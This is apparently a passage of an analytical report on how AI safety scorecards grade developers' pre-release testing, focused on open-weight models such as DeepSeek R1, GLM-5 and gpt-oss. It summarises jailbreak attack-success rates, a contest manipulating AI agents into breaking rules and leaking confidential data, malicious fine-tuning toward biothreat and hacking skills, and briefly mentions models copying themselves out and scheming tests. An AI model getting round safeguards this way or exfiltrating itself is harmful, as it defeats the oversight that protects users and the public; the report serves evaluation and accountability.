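| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% |

R1 resisted none of the 50 prompts, and the institute advised DeepSeek to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before its next release. But the sample was small, and a model that resists 6% of such attacks would still fail on all 50 about one time in twenty. Llama 3.1 405B resisted only two prompts, so it and R1 are hard to tell apart on this test, though both are clearly weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

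Results on the other benchmarks in that edition were more mixed. Stanford's AIR-Bench uses 5,694 prompts across 314 categories of risk to measure how often a model appropriately refuses. R1 scored 0.53, close to xAI's Grok 3 (0.51) and far below OpenAI's o3 (0.85). It did worst on the group of requests that includes cybersecurity, scoring 0.28, the lowest of the six models tested. On TrustLLM, a broader benchmark that also covers truthfulness and fairness, R1 scored 0.62, slightly above o3. R1's main weakness seems to be failing to refuse harmful requests.

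These results describe how R1 behaves after release and are poor evidence of what DeepSeek tested beforehand. GPT-4o complied with 86% of the prompts, yet OpenAI was one of the three companies that the institute credited with substantive dangerous-capability testing. The results also do not show how dangerous R1 is, because whether a model refuses to help with a weapon does not show how useful its help would be.

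Cisco's test needed only 50 prompts from a public collection, so DeepSeek could have run something similar before release. It seems fair to infer that DeepSeek either ran no comparable test or saw a result like Cisco's and released the model anyway. It may have seen little point in strengthening refusals that anyone with the weights could remove, but that would have been a reason to test R1 with its refusals removed.

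### A better grade for the same model

In December 2025 the panel graded R1 again. Future of Life Institute staff entered "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek on all six Risk Assessment indicators, where in July they had mostly entered "None". The new wording is more accurate, because a company may run a test without mentioning it. DeepSeek's published record on these indicators had not improved, and the company had again not answered the survey, but its Risk Assessment score rose from 0 to 1.00 and its overall grade from an F to a D.

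| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F (0.00) | D (1.00) | F |
| Current Harms | D- (0.85) | D+ (1.67) | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | F (0.00) | F (0.55) | F |
| Existential Safety | F (0.00) | F (0.00) | F |
| Governance and Accountability | D+ (1.35) | D (1.14) | F |
| Information Sharing | F (0.00) | C- (1.74) | D- |
| Overall | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |

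DeepSeek's D for Risk Assessment is hard to justify under the institute's own grading scale. In that edition, an F meant "no credible assessment", which fits DeepSeek's six "Not Mentioned" entries better than a D does. Alibaba had the same six entries and also scored exactly 1.00, so DeepSeek probably did nothing to earn the higher grade.

The comparison with xAI gives more reason to doubt that the grade measures testing. xAI had published results for Grok 4 on biological, chemical and hacking benchmarks, and told the institute that outsiders had tested the model before release. Its domain score was 1.18, only 0.18 higher than that of a developer that had published no such results. That difference adds 0.03 to the overall score.

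Between the editions, two new reviewers joined and the institute reworded the scale, which could explain the leniency. The new summaries of Chinese regulation gave reviewers little reason to raise DeepSeek's Risk Assessment grade, because the summary for that domain stated that no binding national rule explicitly addressed the most severe risks.

Most of DeepSeek's overall gain came from other domains. Of the 0.65 points it gained, Information Sharing contributed 0.29, Risk Assessment 0.17 and Current Harms 0.14. Reviewers commended DeepSeek's contributions to national safety standards, which helps explain the gain in Information Sharing. HELM Safety, another Stanford benchmark, does not explain the rise in Current Harms, because R1 scored 0.87 on it in both editions. The institute had dropped Cisco's test, on which R1 had come last, and reviewers praised Chinese companies for labelling AI-generated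 content as the law requires, neither of which involved new testing by DeepSeek.

### Back to an F in 2026

DeepSeek's score fell to 0.47 in July 2026, and the panel again gave it an F for Risk Assessment. The Future of Life Institute reported that the companies below Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI offered "little to no substance to assess" in that domain. DeepSeek released V4 after the institute chose the companies for this edition, and its grade did not improve. By then, it had left three surveys unanswered.

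Reviewers judged that DeepSeek and Mistral performed much worse than the other companies on safety benchmarks. DeepSeek's Current Harms grade fell by two steps, and its governance grade fell from a D to an F.

The institute also listed no progress for DeepSeek. In December it had noted that the company's employees were speaking more openly about severe risks and that it had helped write standards for those risks. In July it wrote that DeepSeek's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment", so it attributed even the little credit DeepSeek received mostly to regulation.

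### Untested or undisclosed

DeepSeek could have failed because it did no testing, kept its results private, or tested for risks that the Index does not emphasise. The evidence is strongest for R1, where it rules out the more favourable explanation that DeepSeek published dangerous-capability results with the model and the graders overlooked them.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that language barriers may have affected its reading of non-English documents, so it could have missed something. But DeepSeek also earned no points for testing from the Transparency Index team, which read the Chinese sources and heard back from the company after sending it the draft scores. If DeepSeek had published test results with R1, it could have pointed the team to them.

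That covers only what DeepSeek published at release. The Index's entries for R1 would not necessarily include any tests that DeepSeek published months later or described outside a model card. Later publication could show that DeepSeek had been more careful than its grades suggest, but it would not have helped people deciding in January 2025 whether to use the weights.

The reviewers had no dangerous-capability results for R1, so the Risk Assessment grade cannot reflect any. An F therefore does not mean that DeepSeek's models are unusually capable of causing severe harm. R1 might or might not be able to give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon.

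DeepSeek may have run no safety tests on R1. That would explain every entry for the model, but so would running tests without disclosing them. Because DeepSeek has worked on standards for severe risks, someone at the company had probably thought of such tests. Still, a company under pressure to release quickly might skip a test that no law required.

DeepSeek could have tested its models and kept the results private for ordinary reasons, such as legal exposure or a wish not to show others which dangerous skills a model has. The survey let companies describe outside tests without publishing the results, and Zhipu gained credit in December by doing so. But the institute publishes survey responses in full, so a company that wanted to keep its testing confidential had a reason not to reply. DeepSeek's lack of a reply is about as consistent with confidential testing as with no testing.

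DeepSeek probably did some safety testing, since Chinese rules require a security assessment for public-facing AI services. But passing that assessment would not show that DeepSeek had tested for the severe risks that matter most to the panel. It could have checked its chatbot carefully for illegal or offensive content without measuring whether R1 could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

The last explanation is compatible with either of the other two. Most plausibly, DeepSeek tested for the harms its regulators cared about, but the evidence doesn't show whether it also tested for severe ones.

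If DeepSeek already tests for severe risks, it could improve its grade quickly by publishing the results, and if it doesn't, it needs to start before its next release. In July 2025 the institute told DeepSeek to do more risk assessment and publish its evaluations, and in December it asked for "basic model evaluations". Its July 2026 recommendations call for a safety framework, more safety research and a whistleblowing policy, but do not mention testing models before release.

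## Whether the criteria fit models that anyone can download

The scorecards apply the same criteria to every developer, whether or not it publishes its weights. Most criteria suit both kinds, but a few work differently once users can run and change a model without the developer. One complaint is that these criteria punish developers for being open, and another is that they are too lenient because they barely cover what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards. The evidence supports the second complaint more strongly. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is an example of what a stricter criterion could reward.

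### Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning

For the Index's indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, in the Current Harms domain, staff at the Future of Life Institute distinguished between two practices in July 2025. A company can offer fine-tuning as a service and host the resulting model itself, which keeps its filters in place. Or it can publish the weights, with or without tamper-resistant safeguards. Staff recorded this:

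| Company | Weights of the flagship | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected | Fine-tuning service for Claude 3 Haiku |
| OpenAI | Protected | Fine-tuning services for GPT-4o and o4-mini |
| Google DeepMind | Protected | Fine-tuning service for Gemini 2.0 Flash; published the weights of its Gemma models |
| xAI | Protected | Published the weights of Grok 1 |
| Meta | Published | None listed |
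| DeepSeek | Published | None listed |
| Zhipu | Published | None listed |

Five of the seven companies had published the weights of at least one model, and none of the five had added tamper-resistant safeguards. The indicator therefore showed little more than whether a company's flagship model was public. An open-weight developer could score well on it only by adding tamper-resistant safeguards.

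Judging Google's Gemma less strictly than Meta's Llama makes some sense, because the danger depends on what a model can do. But whether a model is its developer's flagship is only a rough guide to its capabilities, since one company's second-best model may be more capable than another's best.

The indicator's effect on the grades was probably small. If reviewers weighted all eight Current Harms indicators equally and gave Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek an F for this one, changing that F to an A would have added 0.08 to each company's overall score. Meta would have risen from 1.06 to 1.14, still a D, and DeepSeek from 0.37 to 0.45, still an F. Zhipu would have reached 0.70, the lowest score that earns a D-.

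### Safety benchmarks on the unmodified model

The benchmarks in the same domain test models as their developers released them. Open-weight models did reasonably well on some of these benchmarks in July 2025. On HELM Safety, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.91, level with Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of xAI's Grok 3, which scored 0.86. On TrustLLM, Zhipu's GLM-4 tied for first place with Claude 4 Opus at 0.64, but all seven models scored between 0.60 and 0.64.

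These benchmarks may even overstate the safety of open-weight models, because much of the score depends on refusals that a user can train away. The Future of Life Institute cites research showing that fine-tuning efficiently undid Llama 2's safety training and can weaken safeguards even when the user does not intend it.

The benchmarks are more useful when the person running the model is not the one trying to misuse it. The July 2025 edition included results from a contest, run on the Gray Swan platform with the UK's AI Security Institute, in which participants tried to manipulate AI agents into breaking their rules, for example by revealing confidential information. They succeeded in 5.9% of chats with Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 2.46% for OpenAI's o3 and 1.45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That comparison is useful to a business building an agent on Llama, but it doesn't measure the safety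 of a copy that a hostile user has retrained.

### System prompts and behaviour specifications

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives a chatbot before the user types anything. One Information Sharing indicator covers whether companies publish their system prompts. In July 2025, staff noted that whoever hosts a downloaded Meta, DeepSeek or Zhipu model chooses its prompt, but that the three companies did not disclose the prompts in their own hosted services.

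This seems fair. A downloaded model has no single system prompt to disclose, but DeepSeek's own chatbot does, and DeepSeek could publish it as easily as a closed developer could.

Staff made a similar allowance for behaviour specifications, which describe how a developer wants its model to act. They noted that the three companies had no detailed specification, but that users could modify the models because the weights were public. This is a weaker excuse, because a specification would tell users what the developer intended, which they cannot easily learn from the weights.

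According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 only Anthropic published both its system prompts and a behaviour specification. OpenAI published a specification and xAI published some of its prompts, while the other six companies published neither. Meta's flagship model was closed by then, so the allowance for public weights no longer applied to it.

### Securing weights that a company plans to publish

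Stelling and colleagues define containment measures as security controls that stop people from stealing a model and stop the model from copying itself out of the company's control. Scoring these measures still makes sense for developers that give their models away, because they need to keep the weights private until they have finished testing, and permanently if the tests show that the model is too dangerous to publish. They also need to protect any test versions without safeguards.

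The containment criteria make little difference to the overall score. In the SaferAI scores that the Future of Life Institute reproduced in July 2025, containment accounted for about 6% of the total. Meta scored 0% for containment measures and 38% for setting thresholds that would require them. Leaving containment out would have raised Meta's overall score from 26% to about 27%.

SaferAI's criteria for deployment measures fit open-weight models less well than closed ones. These measures are safeguards against misuse, such as fine-tuning a model to behave safely, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. Meta and Google DeepMind both scored 35% for deployment measures, although such safeguards would protect much less against misuse of a model whose weights Meta had published.

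### Do the criteria penalise openness?

Open-weight developers have some grounds to complain about the criteria. In July 2025 the panel criticised Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek for "further amplifying risks" by releasing their weights in full. Yet the three companies received no credit in the Risk Assessment domain for letting anyone inspect their models, because its indicator on external testing covers only tests before release.

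Open weights also give evaluators much of the independence that the panel found lacking at closed companies. Reviewers thought that outside tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gave limited assurance because the evaluators had to sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI told the institute that it required evaluators to get its approval before publishing, capped their use of the model, and gave them access for two to three weeks at most. Researchers who download R1 can study it for as long as they like and publish what they find without asking DeepSeek.

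Public access lets outside researchers test a model only after its release, too late to change the decision to publish it. Such access deserves credit for transparency and for helping researchers, but it cannot replace testing before release. One of the Index's Existential Safety indicators already counts access to models as support for outside research, and in July 2025 reviewers acknowledged that public weights allow "the highest level of privacy" because users can run the models themselves.

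Developers of open-weight models do not consistently score lower than developers of closed ones. In July 2025 Meta, whose flagship model was open-weight, scored 1.65 for Current Harms, while xAI, whose flagship was closed, scored 1.50. In July 2026 Zhipu, an open-weight developer, got a C- in that domain, and Meta, which had by then closed its flagship, got a D-. IBM had the highest score on the Transparency Index, with an open-weight model.

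### Are the criteria too lenient?

The leniency complaint is about what the tests cover. A developer can test a model with its refusals intact, publish good results and then release weights that anyone can alter. Two kinds of test would give a better picture:

- **Testing a helpful-only version** shows roughly what a user would have after removing the refusals.
- **Testing a version trained further on a dangerous task**, such as planning the production of a pathogen, shows what a determined user might achieve by investing more effort.

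In July 2025, the Index's indicator on elicitation covered whether companies disclosed using helpful-only versions of their models or fine-tuning them for specific tasks. The Future of Life Institute wrote that companies should do such fine-tuning in areas like biological risk, "especially if model weights will be made generally available". The institute's staff found that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested helpful-only versions, but found no company that reported fine-tuning its model for a dangerous task.

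That guidance had little effect on the grades. If reviewers counted every indicator in a domain equally, elicitation would make up one thirty-sixth of the overall score, so even an A+ would add only 0.12. The indicator was the same for all companies, although a missing test matters more when the model's weights will be public. A company that relies on removable safeguards, as Meta did for Muse Spark, could publish the weights and keep the same credit for its tests.

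SaferAI's criterion on matching the effort of real attackers accounts for less than 2% of its total, and it rewards only written promises.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger model dangerous before releasing the weights.

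Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this method malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two areas, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score on each attempt:

- For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and let the model browse the web while it practised.
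- For cybersecurity, they had the model work as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden piece of text to find.

They then compared the modified versions with open and closed models on tests of dangerous capabilities. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology compared with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

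OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either area, even after robust fine-tuning with OpenAI's training technology. According to Wallace and colleagues, the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

OpenAI's fine-tuning test is much better evidence about an open-weight model than a refusal benchmark, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and judged the result against its own threshold. The test also reflects the methods available in 2025, and users will have better ones later. However, outsiders can fine-tune the public weights themselves and check whether OpenAI underestimated the danger.

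OpenAI's finding that the modified model stayed below "High" would matter even if no other open-weight model existed. Its comparison with other open-weight models is weaker support for a release, as it was for Meta's Muse Glimmer, and OpenAI found a comparable model on most of the biology tests but not all.

### Did the Index credit the test?

The Future of Life Institute could not have credited OpenAI's test in its July 2025 edition, because it stopped collecting evidence in June and graded OpenAI on o3. In the July 2026 edition, it graded OpenAI on GPT-5.5, another closed model. Risk Assessment covers companies' current flagship models, so a test of gpt-oss does not fit easily there. The institute did not list the test among OpenAI's highlights in 2026, although it did list "strong external testing". It does not publish individual reviewers' full reasons, so some may still have considered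 gpt-oss.

The release could have counted against OpenAI. If staff treated gpt-oss as they had treated Google's Gemma, the Index would record that OpenAI had published the weights, but OpenAI would get no credit for testing the worst case first. A company would then gain nothing on the scorecard by repeating such a test.

### What an indicator for open-weight releases would cover

The published material already contains most of a usable indicator. OpenAI proposes testing the modifications that a malicious user could feasibly make, and Wallace and colleagues hope that others will use their method to estimate the harm from future releases. Graders could turn this into a few questions for any developer about to publish weights:

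- Did it test a version without refusals, and a version trained further on dangerous tasks, before the release?
- Which risks did it cover, and did the model have the tools and training that a capable attacker could provide?
- Did the modified model stay below a threshold that the developer had set in advance, with a margin for better methods later?
- Did anyone outside the company check the work, and could they publish their conclusions?
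- What result would have stopped the release?

The last three questions go beyond what OpenAI proposed and address the weaknesses in its own test. Graders would have to accept a summary of the training methods, because a full description could help attackers. They would also need to apply the questions to every open-weight model a company releases, not only its flagship, or they would miss gpt-oss and Gemma.

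The Index had no separate indicator of this kind among its 37 in July 2026, and SaferAI had none among the criteria that the institute reproduced in 2025. The Transparency Index's five risk indicators do not cover modified versions either. The Index's elicitation indicator comes closest, and the institute could strengthen it without adding a new one. Staff could record separately whether each open-weight developer tested a fine-tuned version, and tell reviewers that a missing test should count more heavily against a developer when anyone can download its model.

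## Whether the grades follow differences in pre-release testing

The AI Safety Index is good at separating developers that publish thorough tests from those that publish few or none. It is much worse at distinguishing among the companies near the bottom, which include most of the open-weight developers. The overall grades of these companies depend mainly on things other than testing. In both July 2025 and July 2026, the Index placed a company that had published less about its tests above one that had published more.

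### The five developers side by side

The table shows the evidence that Future of Life Institute staff gave reviewers in the two July editions, and the grades that followed. "None" means staff found none.

| Edition | Developer and model | Dangerous-capability results | Outside testers named | Safety framework | Risk Assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Types of test listed, no results | None | Yes | D | D |
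| 2025 | Zhipu, GLM-4 | None | None | No | F | F |
| 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | None | None | No | F | F |
| 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark (closed) | Yes | Eight | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| 2026 | Zhipu, GLM-5 | None | None | No | F | D- |
| 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None | No | F | D- |
| 2026 | DeepSeek, V4 | None | None | No | F | F |
| 2026 | Mistral, Large 3 | None | None | No | F | F |

The July 2025 edition did not cover Alibaba or Mistral.

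Meta stands apart from the others in both years, but its evidence improved far more than its grade. Its model card for Llama 4 had about one page on severe risks, while its report on Muse Spark had more than 50, including results. Meta's Risk Assessment grade rose only from a D to a D+. Stricter marking may not fully explain the small rise, because over the same year OpenAI rose from a C to a C+ in that domain and Google DeepMind from a C- to a C+.

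The Index also grades Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly higher than the other companies. In July 2025 they were the only companies with substantive tests for dangerous capabilities, and the lowest of the three scored 1.8 for Risk Assessment, compared with Meta's 1.0. In July 2026 all three received a C+, three steps above Meta.

Meta is the only one of the five open-weight developers that has published a framework, so the table alone cannot show whether Meta's higher grade reflects its tests or its written promises.

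### Four developers with the same F

Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F for Risk Assessment in July 2026, but the evidence about them differed. Zhipu answered the survey and told the Future of Life Institute that it had not commissioned outside testing of GLM-5 before release. The institute's staff also recorded that Zhipu released the same version that went through its final safety evaluations, which implies that it ran some, but they found no details. They found no public mention of outside testing for the other three companies, which may still have arranged it.

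Zhipu received a D+ in December 2025, when its survey response described outside tests. Its later fall to an F is one of the few changes among the lowest-graded companies that match a change in what a company reported. However, DeepSeek and Alibaba fell from a D to an F in the same edition with no such change, so part of Zhipu's fall may also have come from a change in grading.

Zhipu had published one result that bears on a dangerous capability. GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Institute staff noted the score but said it was "not related to risk assessment". When Anthropic used the same benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7, staff listed it as part of the company's risk assessment.

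The distinction is defensible because Anthropic reported CyberGym alongside other tests and an overall judgement of the model's cyber risk, while Zhipu reported only the score. A benchmark score doesn't show that anyone at the company asked whether the model was safe to release. But Zhipu's score is just as useful to someone who wants to know what GLM-5 can do, and Zhipu could probably have earned some credit by explaining what the score meant for attackers.

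The four developers' overall scores still differ, because other domains separate them:

| Domain | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F | F | F | F |
| Current Harms | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety Frameworks | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | F | D- | F | F |
| Information Sharing | D | D | D- | D- |
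| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | F (0.33) |

Zhipu's overall score was 0.55 higher than Mistral's, so its six domain scores added up to about 3.3 points more. Between 1.0 and 2.0 of those points come from Current Harms, where Zhipu got a C- (1.7 to just below 2.0) and Mistral got an F (below 0.7). Risk Assessment can account for less than 0.7 in either direction. Zhipu's D- is therefore weak evidence that it tests its models better than Mistral, because its lead comes largely from benchmark scores and the other contents of Current Harms.

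Reviewers also gave some credit for openness outside Risk Assessment. Under Current Harms, they praised Alibaba for its "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity", meaning its model's tendency to misbehave. In Risk Assessment, however, staff entered "Not Mentioned" for Alibaba's tests of scheming and misalignment.

In July 2025 readers could see that Zhipu had scored 0.35 for Risk Assessment and DeepSeek 0, although both got an F. In 2026 the institute published only letter grades for the domains, so readers can no longer see any similar difference among these four developers.

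### When the overall order reverses the testing order

xAI is a useful comparison because it has finished close to the open-weight developers since July 2025. In that edition it had published no model card for Grok 3 and scored 0 for Risk Assessment, compared with Meta's 1.0. It still finished ahead of Meta overall, by 1.23 to 1.06. Its lead came from Governance and Accountability, where it scored 1.85 and Meta 0.85, and from Information Sharing, where it scored 2.3 and Meta 1.0.

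By July 2026, xAI ranked below Zhipu and Alibaba overall, even though it received a D- for Risk Assessment and they both received an F. xAI had published results for Grok 4.1 on biology, chemistry, hacking and deception, and had tested for dangerous skills with the safeguards removed. Reviewers still found "gaping holes", including no data on whether the model could speed up AI research. xAI ranked lower overall mainly because it received an F for Current Harms, after reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of minors.

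Neither result is a mistake. A company whose product generates abusive images deserves a low safety grade, whatever tests it ran for biological weapons. But the overall ranking could easily mislead someone deciding which model's weights to worry about, because in these cases it is the reverse of what the evidence on testing would suggest.

In July 2025, xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all scored 1.5 for Safety Frameworks, but their Risk Assessment scores were 0, 1.0 and 1.8 respectively. xAI got no credit for testing despite having a framework, so written promises are unlikely to explain Meta's higher Risk Assessment grade.

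### How closely SaferAI and the Index agree

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's paper and the July 2025 Index. In the paper, Stelling and colleagues ranked them Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. The Index ranked them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two such orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. The calculation starts from the difference between each company's two ranks:

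| Company | SaferAI rank | Index rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | -2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 6. With five companies, the correlation is:

1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 36 ÷ 120 = 0.7

Five companies are too few for this agreement to establish much, though it sounds fairly strong. Of the 120 ways to order five companies, 14 would match the Index's order at least this closely, so a random ranking would agree with the Index as well as SaferAI's does about 12% of the time.

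The correlation is also very sensitive to small differences in scores. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, and swapping them would raise the correlation to 0.9. It also put Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI, and swapping only those two would lower the correlation to 0.6.

The July 2025 Index used SaferAI's assessments in its Safety Frameworks domain, which could have made the two rankings more alike. Averaging only the other five domains gives the same Index ranking, so the correlation stays at 0.7.

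SaferAI's order is closer to the order of the Index's Risk Assessment scores (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI) than to that of the Index's overall scores. Its correlation with the Risk Assessment order is 0.9. Companies that write more detailed policies may also tend to publish more tests, or the match may be luck. The sample leaves out the developers for which the question is hardest. Meta is the only open-weight developer among the five, and SaferAI has no score for Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

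### Checks that do not rely on disclosure

Both scorecards depend heavily on company documents, so they may agree only because they draw on similar material. Tests that outsiders run themselves are a better check on the grades.

One comes from HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Cisco also used against R1. Stanford includes it in its HELM Safety benchmark, where a score of 1 is the safest. The July 2025 edition of the Index gave these results:

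| Model | Developer | HarmBench score | Risk Assessment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.98 | 2.2 |
| Claude 4 Opus | Anthropic | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 0.65 | 1.8 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 0.45 | 0 |

Stanford had not scored GLM-4. The two columns broadly agree, which is some evidence that the companies with the best-documented tests also released models with stronger safeguards. The columns agree less closely in the middle, where Llama 4 did as well as Gemini although Google had published much more testing.

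Outsiders can also measure an open-weight model's capabilities without its developer's help. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Future of Life Institute staff had found no cyber risk assessment from either developer, so the public can learn things from tests like these that the developers had not told them.

These results cannot fill the gap in the developers' own record. Releasing such a model without publishing an assessment of its hacking risk did less harm if the model is a weak hacker, but its measured ability would not show whether Zhipu or DeepSeek had checked before release. The versions also differ, because the Index covered GLM-5 and a DeepSeek model that staff listed only as "V4". Results for GLM-5.2 are at best a rough guide to GLM-5, and the Index's F for GLM-5 does not apply to GLM-5.2.

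### Testing, disclosure or promises?

The strongest evidence that the Risk Assessment grade depends on disclosure comes from the institute's own page counts. In July 2025 staff recorded how much of each company's model card or technical report dealt with safety, and reviewers had those figures when they graded:

| Company | Pages on general safety tests | Pages on severe risks | Risk Assessment score |
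|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10.5 | 36 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 16 | 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Zhipu | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | No model card | No model card | 0 |

Ranking the companies by total pages gives the same order as ranking them by score, including the tie at the bottom. Reviewers may not have rewarded length itself, since a company that runs more tests has more to write about, and the longer documents also described their tests in more detail. But readers can't use these scores to distinguish a company that tested little from one that tested a lot and wrote little.

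Disclosure alone does not earn credit. Zhipu openly reported that it had commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5 and got the same F as the three developers that did not reply. To score well in Risk Assessment, a company has to run a test, publish it, and explain what the result means for the risk of releasing the model. Missing any of these steps can lead to the same low grade. The grade therefore reflects published testing reasonably well but is a poor measure of testing in general.

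The graders could reply that the difference hardly matters, because poor disclosure is itself a failing. This is a good argument, especially for open-weight models. People who download a model take on its risks and cannot act on tests they never see, and outsiders cannot catch mistakes in unpublished tests. Lawmakers have taken a similar view. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain the same duty to publish summaries of risk assessments as California's SB 53.

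Even so, a company that hides good tests and a company that runs none need different remedies, and the second is more worrying. In July 2025 the institute's grading scale defined an F as "no credible basis for detecting dangerous capabilities", which describes how confident outsiders can be and fits a silent company well. In July 2026 it defined an F as "no credible assessment" and "serious harm uncontrolled". The second phrase is a claim about harm itself, and a developer's silence about its tests is weak evidence for it.

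Regulators may also see tests that the public does not. Chinese regulators may run their own tests during the security assessment that public-facing AI services must pass. The draft standard that providers were using to prepare in mid-2025 listed 29 security risks but, unlike an earlier draft, did not mention frontier risks. Zhipu and Alibaba, like DeepSeek, have therefore probably done more testing for ordinary harms than they have published, but there is less reason to think this of severe harms.

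Mistral is in a similar position in Europe. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which asks developers of the riskiest models to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluators are available. Regulators may learn of unpublished tests that people who download Mistral's models will not know about.

### Whether ratings change what companies do

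There is little direct evidence that safety scorecards change companies' behaviour. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They do not test whether companies respond to the paper's ratings, and they warn that ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of reputation.

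The clearest response to a scorecard so far has been to the Transparency Index, whose draft scores rose after companies replied to them. This shows that companies will disclose more when a grader asks and points are at stake, but not that they test more.

The Future of Life Institute's advice allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In July 2025 it listed changes that each company could make with modest effort, and its 2026 evidence shows which of them followed:

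| Advice in July 2025 | Given to | Followed by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish risk evaluations in model cards | xAI, Meta, Zhipu, DeepSeek | xAI, Meta |
| Publish a safety framework | Zhipu, DeepSeek | Neither |
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta | Anthropic |
| Be more open about outside testing | Google DeepMind | Yes, by naming three testers |

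Companies followed the advice in 4 of these 11 cases. Meta was the only open-weight developer among them, and the results it published were for a closed model. Zhipu has answered every survey since July 2025 but still has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, so engaging with the graders does not reliably lead to action.

The Index may have had little influence even in these four cases. Companies had other reasons to publish, such as new laws and their own earlier promises, and the institute may have recommended steps that some of them already planned to take. There is no comparison group of similar companies that received no grades.

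Some companies moved the other way. The institute advised xAI to strengthen its draft framework, which contained specific capability thresholds and a commitment to let outside red teams test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that the final version, released in August 2025, dropped both. It said only that xAI "may" give outside red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of what it publishes. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, though it had answered every earlier one.

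Mistral could offer a better test, because the Index graded it for the first time in July 2026 and ranked it last. Three months later, Mistral released Large 4 with a published hacking score, a delay before releasing the weights, and plans for outside testing. That would be much better than its record for Large 3. But a model that good at hacking exercises would have attracted scrutiny without any scorecard, and Mistral was using the score to advertise the model. If the institute treats the hacking score as it treated Zhipu's CyberGym result, Mistral will need to publish its outside testers' findings to improve its Risk Assessment grade.
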